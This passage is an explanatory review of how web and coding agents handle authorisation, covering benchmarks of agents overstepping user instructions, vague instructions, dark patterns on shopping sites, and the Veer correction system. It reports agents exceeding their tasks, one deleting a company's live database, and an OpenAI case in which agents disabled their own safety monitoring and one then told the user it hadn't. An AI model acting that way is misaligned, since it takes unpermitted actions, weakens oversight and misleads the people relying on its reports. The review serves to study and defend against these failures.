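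HANSEL also saved people from repeating the agent's work. A source link might open a page without the agent's filters, so the user would have to set them again. With HANSEL, participants reached half of their correct answers without opening another browser, compared with two of 42 when they had only the links. The trace study's ordinary interface already had screenshots of the pages as the agent saw them, so there was less room for improvement.

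Participants in the two studies also had different tasks. Someone who only has to answer "yes" or "no" gains little from a page where they can correct the search. No one has compared the two interfaces on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

HANSEL may cause the same false confidence as the other interface. Zhang and colleagues found a large rise in confidence overall but don't report confidence separately for people who missed an error. They saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had taken them correctly. People using HANSEL failed to correct nine of the 28 wrong answers, although they knew researchers were watching them and wanted correct answers.

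Both studies used questions with a definite answer, so a user who found an error could search again. Checking a purchase would be harder because HANSEL rebuilds a page by repeating the agent's clicks on the live site. For the Lisbon booking, it would have to stop before "Pay" to avoid buying a second ticket, and by then the site might show a different price or different preselected extras.

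## Permission for steps the user never mentioned

An agent may need dozens of clicks to carry out a request like "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday." Listing every click in advance would be more work for the user than booking the flight, so the agent has to decide which unstated steps the user has agreed to.

Some of these steps are part of any flight booking, such as entering the passenger's name and accepting the airline's terms. Others are specific to this site, such as opening the account it requires.

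An agent may also do something helpful that the booking doesn't need, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight.

The riskiest steps widen the agent's access. Suppose a booking site asks for a passport number, and the agent searches the user's email for a scan of the passport. The booking requires the number, but the search can also bring up medical results and messages from friends.

One unstated step can lead to another. After the agent creates the account, the site may email a confirmation link, which gives the agent a reason to open the inbox.

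### A strict standard and a charitable one

A strict standard counts an action as authorised only if the agent can trace it to the user's words. A charitable standard also counts whatever a reasonable person would take the request to include.

| Unstated step | Does the booking need it? | Strict standard | Charitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the passenger's name and date of birth | Yes | Not authorised | Authorised |
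| Accept the airline's terms | Yes | Not authorised | Authorised |
| Create an account | Only on this site | Not authorised | Open to dispute |
| Call the airport | No | Not authorised | Open to dispute |
| Search the user's email for a passport number | No, the user could type it | Not authorised | Open to dispute |

Under the strict standard, the agent must stop at the first form, because the request doesn't mention a date of birth or a set of terms. The agent would have to ask about each one, and the user would almost certainly say yes every time. These questions would use up attention the user needs for the insurance.

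A defender of the strict standard could trace these steps back to "book", because nobody can book a flight without them. The same reasoning would cover creating an account, which this site requires for booking, and using the confirmation email, which it requires for opening the account. The standard then needs a limit on how long such a chain can be, and the user's request doesn't include one.

The strict standard can also be stricter than users want. Yan counted a call to the airport as overreach, yet most participants approved it.

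The charitable standard lets the booking go ahead, but it can justify almost any step that helps. For example, the agent could read the user's inbox to find a passport number, because the booking requires one and a reasonable traveller wants the booking to succeed. Similarly, a prudent traveller would want insurance, so the agent could add it to the booking. Reasonable people disagree about such steps, and the model that judges them is also working to finish the task.

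The agent's technical access also doesn't establish that the user permitted a step. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), which deals with several agents working on shared computer systems, separates what a platform allows an agent to do from the work someone assigned to it. A user who connected their email last month so that the agent could sort newsletters made the passport search possible but didn't ask for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of 695 failures as cases where permission given for one purpose gradually spread to other activities.

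One compromise is for the agent to assume permission for steps that every way of doing the task involves, and to ask about the rest. It would enter the name and accept ordinary terms without asking. It would ask before opening an account, since the user could go to another site, and it would offer to call the airport rather than call unprompted. It would also ask the user for the passport number instead of searching the inbox for it, since the booking can be made without that search. The user would have a few questions to answer, some of which the agent could combine. The model would still have to recognise which steps it could avoid.

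Agency law deals with the same problem between people. Lawyers distinguish express authority, which someone gives in words, from implied authority, which follows from the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the American Law Institute's definition of agency to AI agents, with the user as the principal. Under that definition, an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

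The definition explains why a user can object when an agent exceeds its task, even if the result is good. It doesn't settle whether asking an agent to book a flight also permits it to search the user's inbox. The definition also requires the agent to agree to the arrangement, and it isn't clear that software can agree the way a human travel agent can.

### Overreach that does no damage

Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotions. Emily checks and finds that she has lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the agent made the decisions when Emily had asked only for suggestions. Judging the agent only by the damage it did would miss this failure.

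AuthorizationBench is a benchmark of 286 tasks, expanded from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond a user's instruction. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel and online shopping. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions go too far. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error, but it may not post there from the user's account.

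The agent can always finish the task without exceeding it, but no access control stops it from going further. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal that exceeds the task.

This design avoids a choice between the strict and charitable standards, because the forbidden actions come from cases people had already identified as overreach. But the benchmark doesn't count overreach that isn't on a task's list, so its figures may be too low.

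Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses, with two settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Agents went too far in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, harness and setting to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was almost the same at the low reasoning setting (19.3%) as at the high one (19.1%).

Agents went too far more often in runs with ordinary pressures (23.5%), such as those that can come from a user's settings or from earlier records, than in runs with malicious instructions (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models to resist attacks, whereas an ordinary pressure looks like part of the task.

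The risk of damage didn't restrain the agents much either. In matched pairs of tasks, they took the forbidden action in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. An agent that deletes Emily's promotions without asking may therefore be almost as likely to delete something she needs.

### When the instruction itself is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when an instruction leaves out the action, its target or its limits. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers coding agents that maintain software systems, not agents that use websites. The paper gives the example of PocketOS, which provided software to car-rental businesses. An agent working on PocketOS's test system reportedly deleted the company's live database and backups.

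UnderSpecBench has 69 jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each instruction by varying three things:

- **Intent:** four levels, from a fully stated action to one with little context
- **Target:** four levels, from an exact name to a phrase such as "the old one", which could match several objects
- **Possible damage:** two levels, from a contained system to a shared or live one where nobody could undo a mistake

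The system and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in an agent's behaviour came from the wording. The agents worked without confirmations. After each run, software compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the job required. An agent could do both in one run.

These are the results for runs in which the agent acted:

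| | Exact target | Vaguest target | Clearest intent | Vaguest intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did only what the user intended | 67.9% | 8.6% | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Changed the wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| Did more than required | 31.4% | 87.0% | 47.3% | 66.3% |

Vague targets did far more harm than vague intents. When the target is clear, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it. But when several objects fit the description, the agents usually picked one instead of asking. Even with the vaguest targets, they acted in 59.5% of runs.

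They were also barely more cautious when a mistake would be serious, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones.

When agents acted, they chose a wrong target, took an excessive action or did both in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

The agent took excessive actions most often when it had to use controls that affect a whole system. It did so in 59.8% of runs that involved releasing software or directing traffic and 77.2% of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring, compared with between 14.4% and 37.6% for the other types of job. Changing a shared setting to fix one service can easily change the others too. The 77.2% figure is based on a small number of jobs, and Ji and colleagues treat it as a trend rather than a precise estimate.

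### The harness changes how often a model asks

UnderSpecBench ran Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in OpenCode, an open-source one. The model asked the user a question three times as often in Codex:

| Outcome of the run | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a question and stopped | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run | 18.6% | 25.7% |
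| Did only what the user intended | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Changed the wrong object or did more than required | 32.6% | 32.2% |

Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a specific tool for asking the user, which makes a question an obvious option. They didn't test this explanation. They recommend such a tool because it lets the model ask the user a question instead of stopping silently.

However, the last row shows that the model overstepped no less often in Codex, even though it asked more questions there. It did act less often, but all of the drop was in runs where acting would have been right. A higher rate of asking is therefore weak evidence that a harness prevents mistakes. The scores do understate the value of asking, because nobody answered the questions and the agent might have done the job correctly with an answer.

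None of these rates apply directly to websites. Ji and colleagues deliberately made most of the instructions vague, and four of their five combinations used small models. On a website, the button is also usually beside a particular booking, while a coding agent can delete a whole folder with one command.

The problem with vague targets probably does carry over. "Cancel my Lisbon booking" is ambiguous if the user has two, and an agent that picks the more likely one could cancel the wrong trip. Some account settings also resemble shared controls. If an agent changes the default card to pay for one flight, the site may also charge the user's subscriptions to that card.

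### Do clarifying questions help?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine models as browser agents on 74 tasks, including ordering food, sending emails and booking places to stay. The agents acted only on copies of websites. A language model played the users, who included retired people and managers with a deadline. It rewrote each task in the user's own words and answered the agent's questions. The rewritten tasks could omit some requirements and add others.

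The agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rewritten ones. Only 17.1% of the runs that scored lower with the rewritten instructions did so solely because the user hadn't mentioned something. In 59.9% of those lower-scoring runs, the agent tried to do what the user had said and got it wrong.

Requirements the user never mentioned accounted for 22.9% of the lower-scoring runs with older users and 6.2% of those with experts. If real people are similar, the users who most need an agent to fill in what they leave out may also be the least able to tell whether it did so correctly.

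The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of them concerned something the user had left out. Li and colleagues then required one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting. This didn't help, as the share of requirements it met on the rewritten requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Giving the model a profile of the user didn't recover the loss either.

GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 58.3% to 47.2% when it had to ask about original instructions that involved taking an action. The simulated users answered with conditions that weren't in the instructions, but the scoring software still checked the results against the originals. With a real person, a new condition might be what the agent needed to know.

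The scoring also counted some obedient behaviour as failure. In 11.2% of the lower-scoring runs, the user had asked to see a draft, review the work or finish the task themselves. The agent stopped as requested, and the software marked the task incomplete. Training agents to raise this score would teach them to ignore such requests.

AuthorizationBench gives a more hopeful result. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their permission in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. But the agents chose when to ask, so the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways. PersonaCUABench required agents to ask, but it measured whether they met the task's requirements, not whether they exceeded their permission. Neither test shows whether requiring agents to ask would reduce overreach.

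The quality of an agent's questions may matter more than their number. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, the agent was right about whether it needed to ask in 83.95% of cases. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Neither test involved websites.

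Both methods mainly help an agent find missing information, such as the departure airport. A missing permission is harder to notice, because the agent can continue without it. An agent that can't find the user's passport number will probably ask for it. If the number is in the user's inbox, the agent has no reason to ask unless it considers whether the user would mind the search. In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not when the possible damage was greater. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that unclear limits made agents less compliant, and that agents seldom asked about those limits.

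An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) treats this as a separate response from asking the user or failing to notice that the request left something out. It suits a research report, because the user can read "I assumed you meant 2025" and request a new version. When the agent is booking a flight, the user has to see the assumption before the agent pays.

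Users complain less often about needless questions than about agents exceeding their permission or task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures that users reported. Actions outside the task made up 7.5% of them, consequential actions without permission 4.2%, and needless requests for permission or input 1.2%. Users may not bother to report a needless question, so we can't tell from these figures which problem happens more often.

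### What OpenAI asks of its models

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history. During a later repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The other agent removed a monitoring connection so that a program would match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't.

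Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

The chat-history case shows a weakness in the strict standard, because the agent could cite the user's words even though they were about a different activity. Anyone applying the standard therefore has to check which task an instruction belongs to as well as its wording. The case also shows that agents can overextend restrictions as well as permissions. A web agent told "don't email me while you search for flights" could similarly turn off the airline's cancellation alerts.

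On 29 October, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models should go "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" while remaining faithful to what people intend, which rules out a purely strict standard.

The Spec also limits charitable readings of an instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising models that follow instructions only literally, as well as models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model may predict what the user would choose after thinking it over, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made". For the Lisbon trip, an agent that expects the user to want insurance should mention it and let the user decide.

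That guidance is sensible for extras but less helpful for intermediate steps. An agent that enters the passenger's name is also acting on a prediction, and nobody wants it to ask first. Under the Spec, models should seek clarification as needed, so they still have to judge when to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A useful difficult example would be an agent opening an account that the user could have avoided.

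The new version of the Spec also lets users override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which they previously couldn't do. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

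### Why the user's controls miss these steps

The passport search could get past every control described so far, even if each worked as designed.

The user's standing rules may not cover the search. "Ask before spending money" doesn't apply, because reading email is free. "Never send my private data to strangers" doesn't apply either, since the airline needs the passport number. "Ask before reading my messages" would cover it, but someone who wants a flight has little reason to think of that rule.

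The plan step "Enter passenger details" accurately describes what the agent will do, but a user who reads it will probably imagine the agent typing a name. The user can't object to the agent's search for those details unless the plan lists where each one comes from.

A confirmation appears only if the agent, or the software that checks its actions, treats the step as a separate decision. The agent may instead treat finding the number as part of filling in a form. It then reads the emails without asking, and the user receives only one request, before payment, showing the right flight, passenger and price.

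A demonstration doesn't help much. When the user recorded an earlier booking, they may have copied the passport number from the passport on their desk. The recording shows the number being entered but not where it came from, so a model that repeats the task has to find its own source.

Someone watching the browser might see the agent open the inbox, but not if it reads email through a separate connection. The user might also miss the problem in a later review, because they have little reason to read the trace closely when the booking is correct.

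*AM-Bench* recommends that users say in advance which data sources an agent may use and which changes need approval. It also suggests separating permission to read a report from permission to open the records behind it. These recommendations are based on the test results, but the benchmark didn't test whether they work. A traveller could write, "Ask me for any personal details you don't have, and don't look in my email." This covers the passport number, but the traveller would have to foresee the problem to write it.

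Software could instead ask the first time a task needs a new source of data, regardless of the agent's assessment of the step. For the Lisbon trip, the request might read "Allow access to your email for this booking?" The permission would have to end with the task. Otherwise, the access the user gave for sorting newsletters would still apply, and the agent could search the inbox without asking.

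## Consequences carried by the state of the page

An agent can produce a result the user didn't agree to even when the user agreed to every step it took. On the Lisbon site, clicking "Pay" is the right step, but because of the state of the page, it also buys insurance and signs the user up for emails.

*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent clicks "Checkout" to buy the product the user requested, but the shop has added a warranty to the basket. If software blocks the click, the user doesn't get the product, but if it allows the click, the user also pays for the warranty.

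This can happen without any trickery. If the user sent their last order to their sister, the shop may still have her address selected, and the same click on "Pay" will send her the next order too.

### Why approving the click isn't enough

The problem for confirmations can be set out as an argument:

1. A confirmation usually describes an action, such as paying for the flight.
2. What the action does depends partly on the page state, such as which boxes are ticked.
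3. The user can approve the description without knowing the page state.
4. The user's approval therefore doesn't show that they agreed to everything the action did.

One reply is that confirmations should also describe consequences. The argument no longer applies to a consequence that the prompt states clearly. But even the Verifiable Action Card, which shows the amount and the recipient, would omit the insurance and the marketing consent.

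Another reply is that people who approve an action accept what comes with it, as they do when they sign a contract without reading every clause. This is reasonable for things every booking involves, such as the airline's cancellation terms, but less convincing for the insurance, because the user can book the flight without it. Also, unlike someone who books the flight themselves, a user who answers an agent's question may never have seen the page.

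A user who answers "yes" to "Shall I pay for the flight?" may also want insurance, as some travellers do, but the answer is poor evidence of that.

### How often agents accept what the page has set

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, four test websites for shopping, news, streaming and health records. The researchers can turn each of its 14 dark patterns on or off. One adds a warranty to the basket with every product. Another shows a large "Accept All Cookies" button and hides the option to refuse behind several clicks.

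They tested six agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in 88 scenarios with one dark pattern each. On average, the agents fell for the pattern in 41% of runs:

| Agent | Fell for the dark pattern | Finished the task but fell for it | Finished the task and avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72.3% | 40.5% | 15.9% |
| BrowserUse | 69.3% | 46.2% | 13.6% |
| DoBrowser | 46.2% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
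| VisualWebArena | 31.4% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 5.0% | 17.9% |
| Agent-E | 12.1% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Skyvern and BrowserUse finished the most tasks, but the dark pattern worked in most of the tasks they finished. Agent-E looks much safer, but it failed about 70% of its tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents failed the task and avoided the pattern. In most, the agent got stuck or stopped before the pattern could take effect.

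Several dark patterns together can also be worse than one. BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on a news site. When the site also opened three kinds of pop-up, the agent started clicking on things behind the pop-ups and pressed "donate now".

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each generated site also had a version without the dark pattern. On those versions, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome, so the dark patterns were responsible for the difference between the two versions.

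These are the shares of generated tasks in which the dark pattern worked. The last column covers "sneaking", which includes preselected extras, items added to the basket and hidden fees:

| | All dark patterns | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in the Magnitude agent | 68.3% | 86.2% |
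| o3, in the Browser-Use agent | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 54.5% |

The study's main figure of over 70% applies to the first four rows, where the models ran in a simple harness. The two ready-made agents did somewhat better.

The 200 human participants, who didn't know the study was about dark patterns, did much better than the agents overall. But they did worst on sneaking, which worked on them more often than on o3. A user who books the Lisbon flight without an agent could easily buy the insurance too.

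Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. The patterns worked on the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL in 38.5% of tasks and on the largest in 73.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason for longer, the patterns' success rate against it rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, it had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up appeared with a message to "secure" a particular one. With little reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another air fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised one.

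A safer, narrower conclusion is that general ability doesn't by itself protect an agent. The largest Qwen model also completed over three times as many tasks as the smallest, so the smallest may often have failed before the pattern could work. Longer reasoning made no difference to o3, and GPT-5 fell for fewer patterns than GPT-4o.

### When the basket changes by itself

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes the test closest to the case of the insurance on the Lisbon site. Its software, WebDecept, changes a test shop while an agent is using it. In one scenario, a donation appears in the basket when the agent reaches it. In another, the total is 20% higher than it should be.

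The researchers tested five models on 45 shopping tasks with two sets of instructions. One contained only a warning that websites might not be trustworthy. The other told the agent to check, before paying, that the basket contained only what the user had requested and that the prices added up, and to stop if the total was wrong.

These are the results when the shop added a donation:

| Model | Paid with the donation, short warning | Paid with the donation, detailed rules | Tasks completed, short warning | Tasks completed, detailed rules |
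|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 11% | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14% | 42% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 27% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 26% | 17% | 10% |

The first two columns count only runs in which the agent reached the altered basket, so these rates aren't directly comparable with TrickyArena's 41%. With only the short warning, every agent that had the chance to buy the donation did. The detailed rules prevented most of these purchases, but GPT-5.1 completed very few tasks under them.

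The rules worked much less well on the inflated total. Depending on the model, 75% to 100% of the runs that reached it still went ahead. GPT-5.1 missed the 20% increase every time, but caught more of the errors when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount. On the Lisbon site, checking the sum wouldn't help, because €80 and €18 do add up to €98, so the agent has to compare what it is buying with what the user requested.

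GPT-5.1 almost never clicked on a misleading pop-up, with or without the detailed rules. Resisting an obvious trick is evidently a different skill from noticing a subtle change to the basket. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the same gap when Yang and colleagues ran it on these tasks without any protection. It fell for the ordinary pop-up in 2 of 45 runs and for the added donation in 37 of 45.

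### Misreading ordinary switches

Agents also get page state wrong when nobody is trying to mislead them. *WebSP-Eval* (Viswanathan Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 privacy and security tasks, such as turning off marketing cookies or hiding a name on reviews. The tasks were on 28 live websites, with no dark patterns added.

Almost half of the tasks involved a toggle (an on-off switch). Mistakes with toggles directly caused failures in more than 45% of those tasks for four of the eight models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemma 3 27B. Gemini 3 Pro failed this way in 18% of them, and it completed 82.5% of all the tasks when it had to find the settings by itself.

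Clicking a link does the same thing every time, but clicking a toggle turns a setting on or off depending on its current state. To test whether the models accounted for this, the researchers ran 62 tasks twice, once with the relevant settings on and once with them off. Most of the tasks involved turning something off. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded both times in 22 tasks. In another 19 it succeeded only when the settings started on, and in eight only when they started off. Models often clicked a switch that was already in the right position.

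On the Lisbon site, an agent trying to refuse marketing emails could therefore find an empty box and tick it. The agent might record this as "updated marketing preferences", which would sound right to the user.

Some settings change only when the user saves them. On the games site Steam, Gemini 3 Pro turned off two kinds of message as requested, but didn't scroll down to "Save Changes", so both stayed on. The page had looked correct just before the agent left it. A system that checks the agent's work would need to confirm that the site had stored the change.

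### People supervising an agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared agents alone, people alone, and people supervising an agent on 16 tasks they built, each with a different dark pattern.

Six agents did the tasks first, and some noticed a problem but carried on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked. In another task, the site had added a duplicate item to the basket, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed it but went to the checkout anyway. A warning that only points out such problems wouldn't have helped in these cases.

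OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding the pattern in 11 tasks and stopping to ask the user in the other five. Twenty-two people then each did eight tasks alone and supervised recorded runs of Operator on the other eight. They could pause the video, let it continue to show that they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed.

These are the shares of participants who avoided the dark pattern in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask, and in the task with the extra item:

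| Dark pattern | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Information disguised as unimportant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Account that only seems to be required | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Extra item in the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show improvements in ten, declines in two and no change in four, where everyone avoided the pattern in both conditions. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so a difference of one or two people changes it noticeably.

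Operator itself accounts for some of these improvements. When it first did the tasks, it avoided the extra item without help, so a person watching had little to do. Asking at the right moment helped only if the person then made the right decision, so the rows where Operator had stopped to ask are a better test of the supervisor. Results in those rows range from 25% to about 82%.

The recordings also made it easier to refuse, since stopping a real booking would have left participants without a flight. Participants often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. This counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed the pattern. They also couldn't take over and untick a box, as a user of a live agent could.

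Participants said they hadn't noticed anything manipulative in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Tang and colleagues call this *attentional tunnelling*, meaning that people followed what the agent was doing and overlooked the rest of the page. After the agent chose a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones."

Eight people said they switched between the agent's written plan and the browser, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. On the Lisbon site, someone trying to work out why the agent chose a flight has less attention for the small box above the button.

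### Veer: correcting the page before the click

Veer, Yang and colleagues' system, sits between the agent and the browser. When the agent chooses an action, Veer checks what the action would do in the current page state. If the action is right but would have an unauthorised consequence, Veer changes the page before the action runs.

For the Lisbon booking, it would work like this:

1. **Fix what the user authorised.** Before checking any actions, Veer extracts the permissions from "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday." It must support each one with words from the request. The website can show which flight is cheapest, but nothing on it can add a permission.
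2. **Track the page state.** Veer records relevant settings from the current page and earlier ones. If the site preselected the insurance two pages ago, Veer still has a record of it when the agent reaches the payment form.
3. **Predict the consequence.** The agent chooses to click "Pay". Veer predicts that this will buy the flight and the insurance and give the marketing consent. It classifies the result as unauthorised because the request doesn't support the last two. If it were uncertain, it would look for more evidence, and stop the task if it still couldn't decide.
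4. **Plan the correction.** Veer specifies what must change (the insurance and the consent), what the page should look like afterwards, and what must stay the same (the flight and the passenger's details). It then plans every click before making any of them, because trying things out would change the live page.
5. **Check each step.** Veer removes the insurance and checks that it has gone. If the site opens an "Are you sure?" window and keeps the insurance, Veer makes a new plan with the same aim. It does the same with the consent box.
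6. **Return control to the agent.** Once the page matches the aim, the agent continues from there and can pay €80 for the flight alone.

In one test, a user asked an agent for the date of their last flu shot. The health site presented a broad request for consent to share medical data, and the agent was about to accept it. Veer declined the request, and the agent then found the date.

Yang and colleagues tested Veer on TrickyArena and WebDecept with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Their main measure, safe completion, counts a task only if the agent finished it and no dark pattern worked. The score that Levy and colleagues used for standing rules also credits only clean successes. On TrickyArena with single dark patterns, the unprotected agent finished 71 of 88 tasks but only 53 safely, a safe completion rate of 60.2%.

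| | One dark pattern | Several dark patterns | WebDecept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 88 | 68 | 315 |
| Safe completion, no protection | 60.2% | 38.2% | 28.6% |
| Safe completion, best other defence | 69.3% | 42.6% | 38.7% |
| Safe completion, Veer | 85.2% | 67.6% | 41.0% |
| Dark pattern worked, no protection | 29.5% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| Dark pattern worked, Veer | 4.5% | 14.7% | 0.3% |

Veer raised safe completion for each combination of two agents and two models on all three sets of tasks. The gains in these 12 comparisons ranged from 4.8 to 29.4 percentage points.

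Changing the page was the most important part of Veer. When the researchers made it block the action instead, safe completion with single patterns fell from 85.2% to 50.0%, which is lower than with no protection. Blocking often prevented the unwanted consequence by leaving the task unfinished. A confirmation with only a "Deny" button would have the same weakness, because the user could refuse the €98 payment but still wouldn't have a flight.

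### Where Veer stops working

WebDecept contains 90 tasks with no safe way to finish once the manipulation appears. Half have the inflated total, and the other half have a link that leads to the wrong place. If the Lisbon site charged €96 for an €80 ticket and offered no way to correct it, Veer would have nothing to untick. At best, it could stop and tell the user, which does not count as safe completion. On the other 225 tasks, Veer raised safe completion from 40.0% to 57.3%, and no dark pattern worked.

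Most of the remaining failures there were ordinary ones, such as an agent not finding the right product. Veer corrects the basket but doesn't take over the task, so it doesn't prevent these failures.

Veer also needs evidence of the problem in the browser, so it can respond to a ticked box but not to a setting that exists only on the company's servers. It can make only the corrections that the site's own buttons allow. If the site sells a flight and insurance only as a package, Veer can't separate them.

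Veer's permission rule is close to the strict standard of authorisation, so when a request is vague, the rule may not determine whether "book" covers opening the account that the site requires.

The tests used websites built for research, where the researchers had already decided which outcomes were bad. They show that Veer can remove a warranty that everyone agrees the user didn't request, but not how often it would remove something a real user wanted.

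### Who should decide what to remove?

Alternatively, the agent could leave the page as it is and list every consequence in the confirmation. For the Lisbon trip, the list might include the flight, the fare, the airline's terms, the new account, the passenger details, the insurance and the marketing consent. The user would then make every decision and could keep the insurance if they wanted it.

But most of these items are part of any booking, and reading them distracts the user from the other two. The list would appear for every purchase, so approval fatigue could make people skip reading it.

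A shorter list could include only what the user didn't ask for. This would take less of the user's attention, but a model would have to determine what the request covers, which is the same judgement Veer makes. If the model wrongly treated insurance as part of "book", the list would omit it and the user would have no reason to look for it.

Letting software correct the page saves more attention because the user doesn't have to answer, but it also moves the decision from the user to another model. That seems a good trade for a marketing consent, which few people would miss and which they can usually give later. It is a worse trade for insurance if the site offers the cover only at the time of booking.

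The software can also mistake the user's own choice for one the site made, because a ticked box looks the same on the page whoever ticked it. Suppose the user added a suitcase on an earlier visit and the site remembered it. The request for "the cheapest flight" doesn't mention a suitcase, so Veer might remove it, and the user would find out at the airport.

Some corrections also outlast the task. Veer's plans can include turning off a data-sharing setting and saving the change, which affects the user's account on later visits. Most people would probably be pleased, but they asked for a flight and may not know that their settings have changed.

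Shi and colleagues raise a similar concern about GPT-5.1, which sometimes removed the added donation and finished the purchase although its instructions were to stop. The user got what they wanted, but if an agent corrects the page without saying so, the user may not learn that the shop adds things to baskets or that the agent ignored an instruction.

As a compromise, the software could correct the page and report the changes in the confirmation it already sends the user: "I removed travel insurance (€18) and marketing emails. Pay €80 for the flight?" The user could restore the insurance before paying, and would have only two unexpected items to consider. None of these studies tested a message like this. It would help with extras that the software found and could remove, but if the software missed the ticked consent box, the message would mention only the insurance and the user would probably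 approve the payment.
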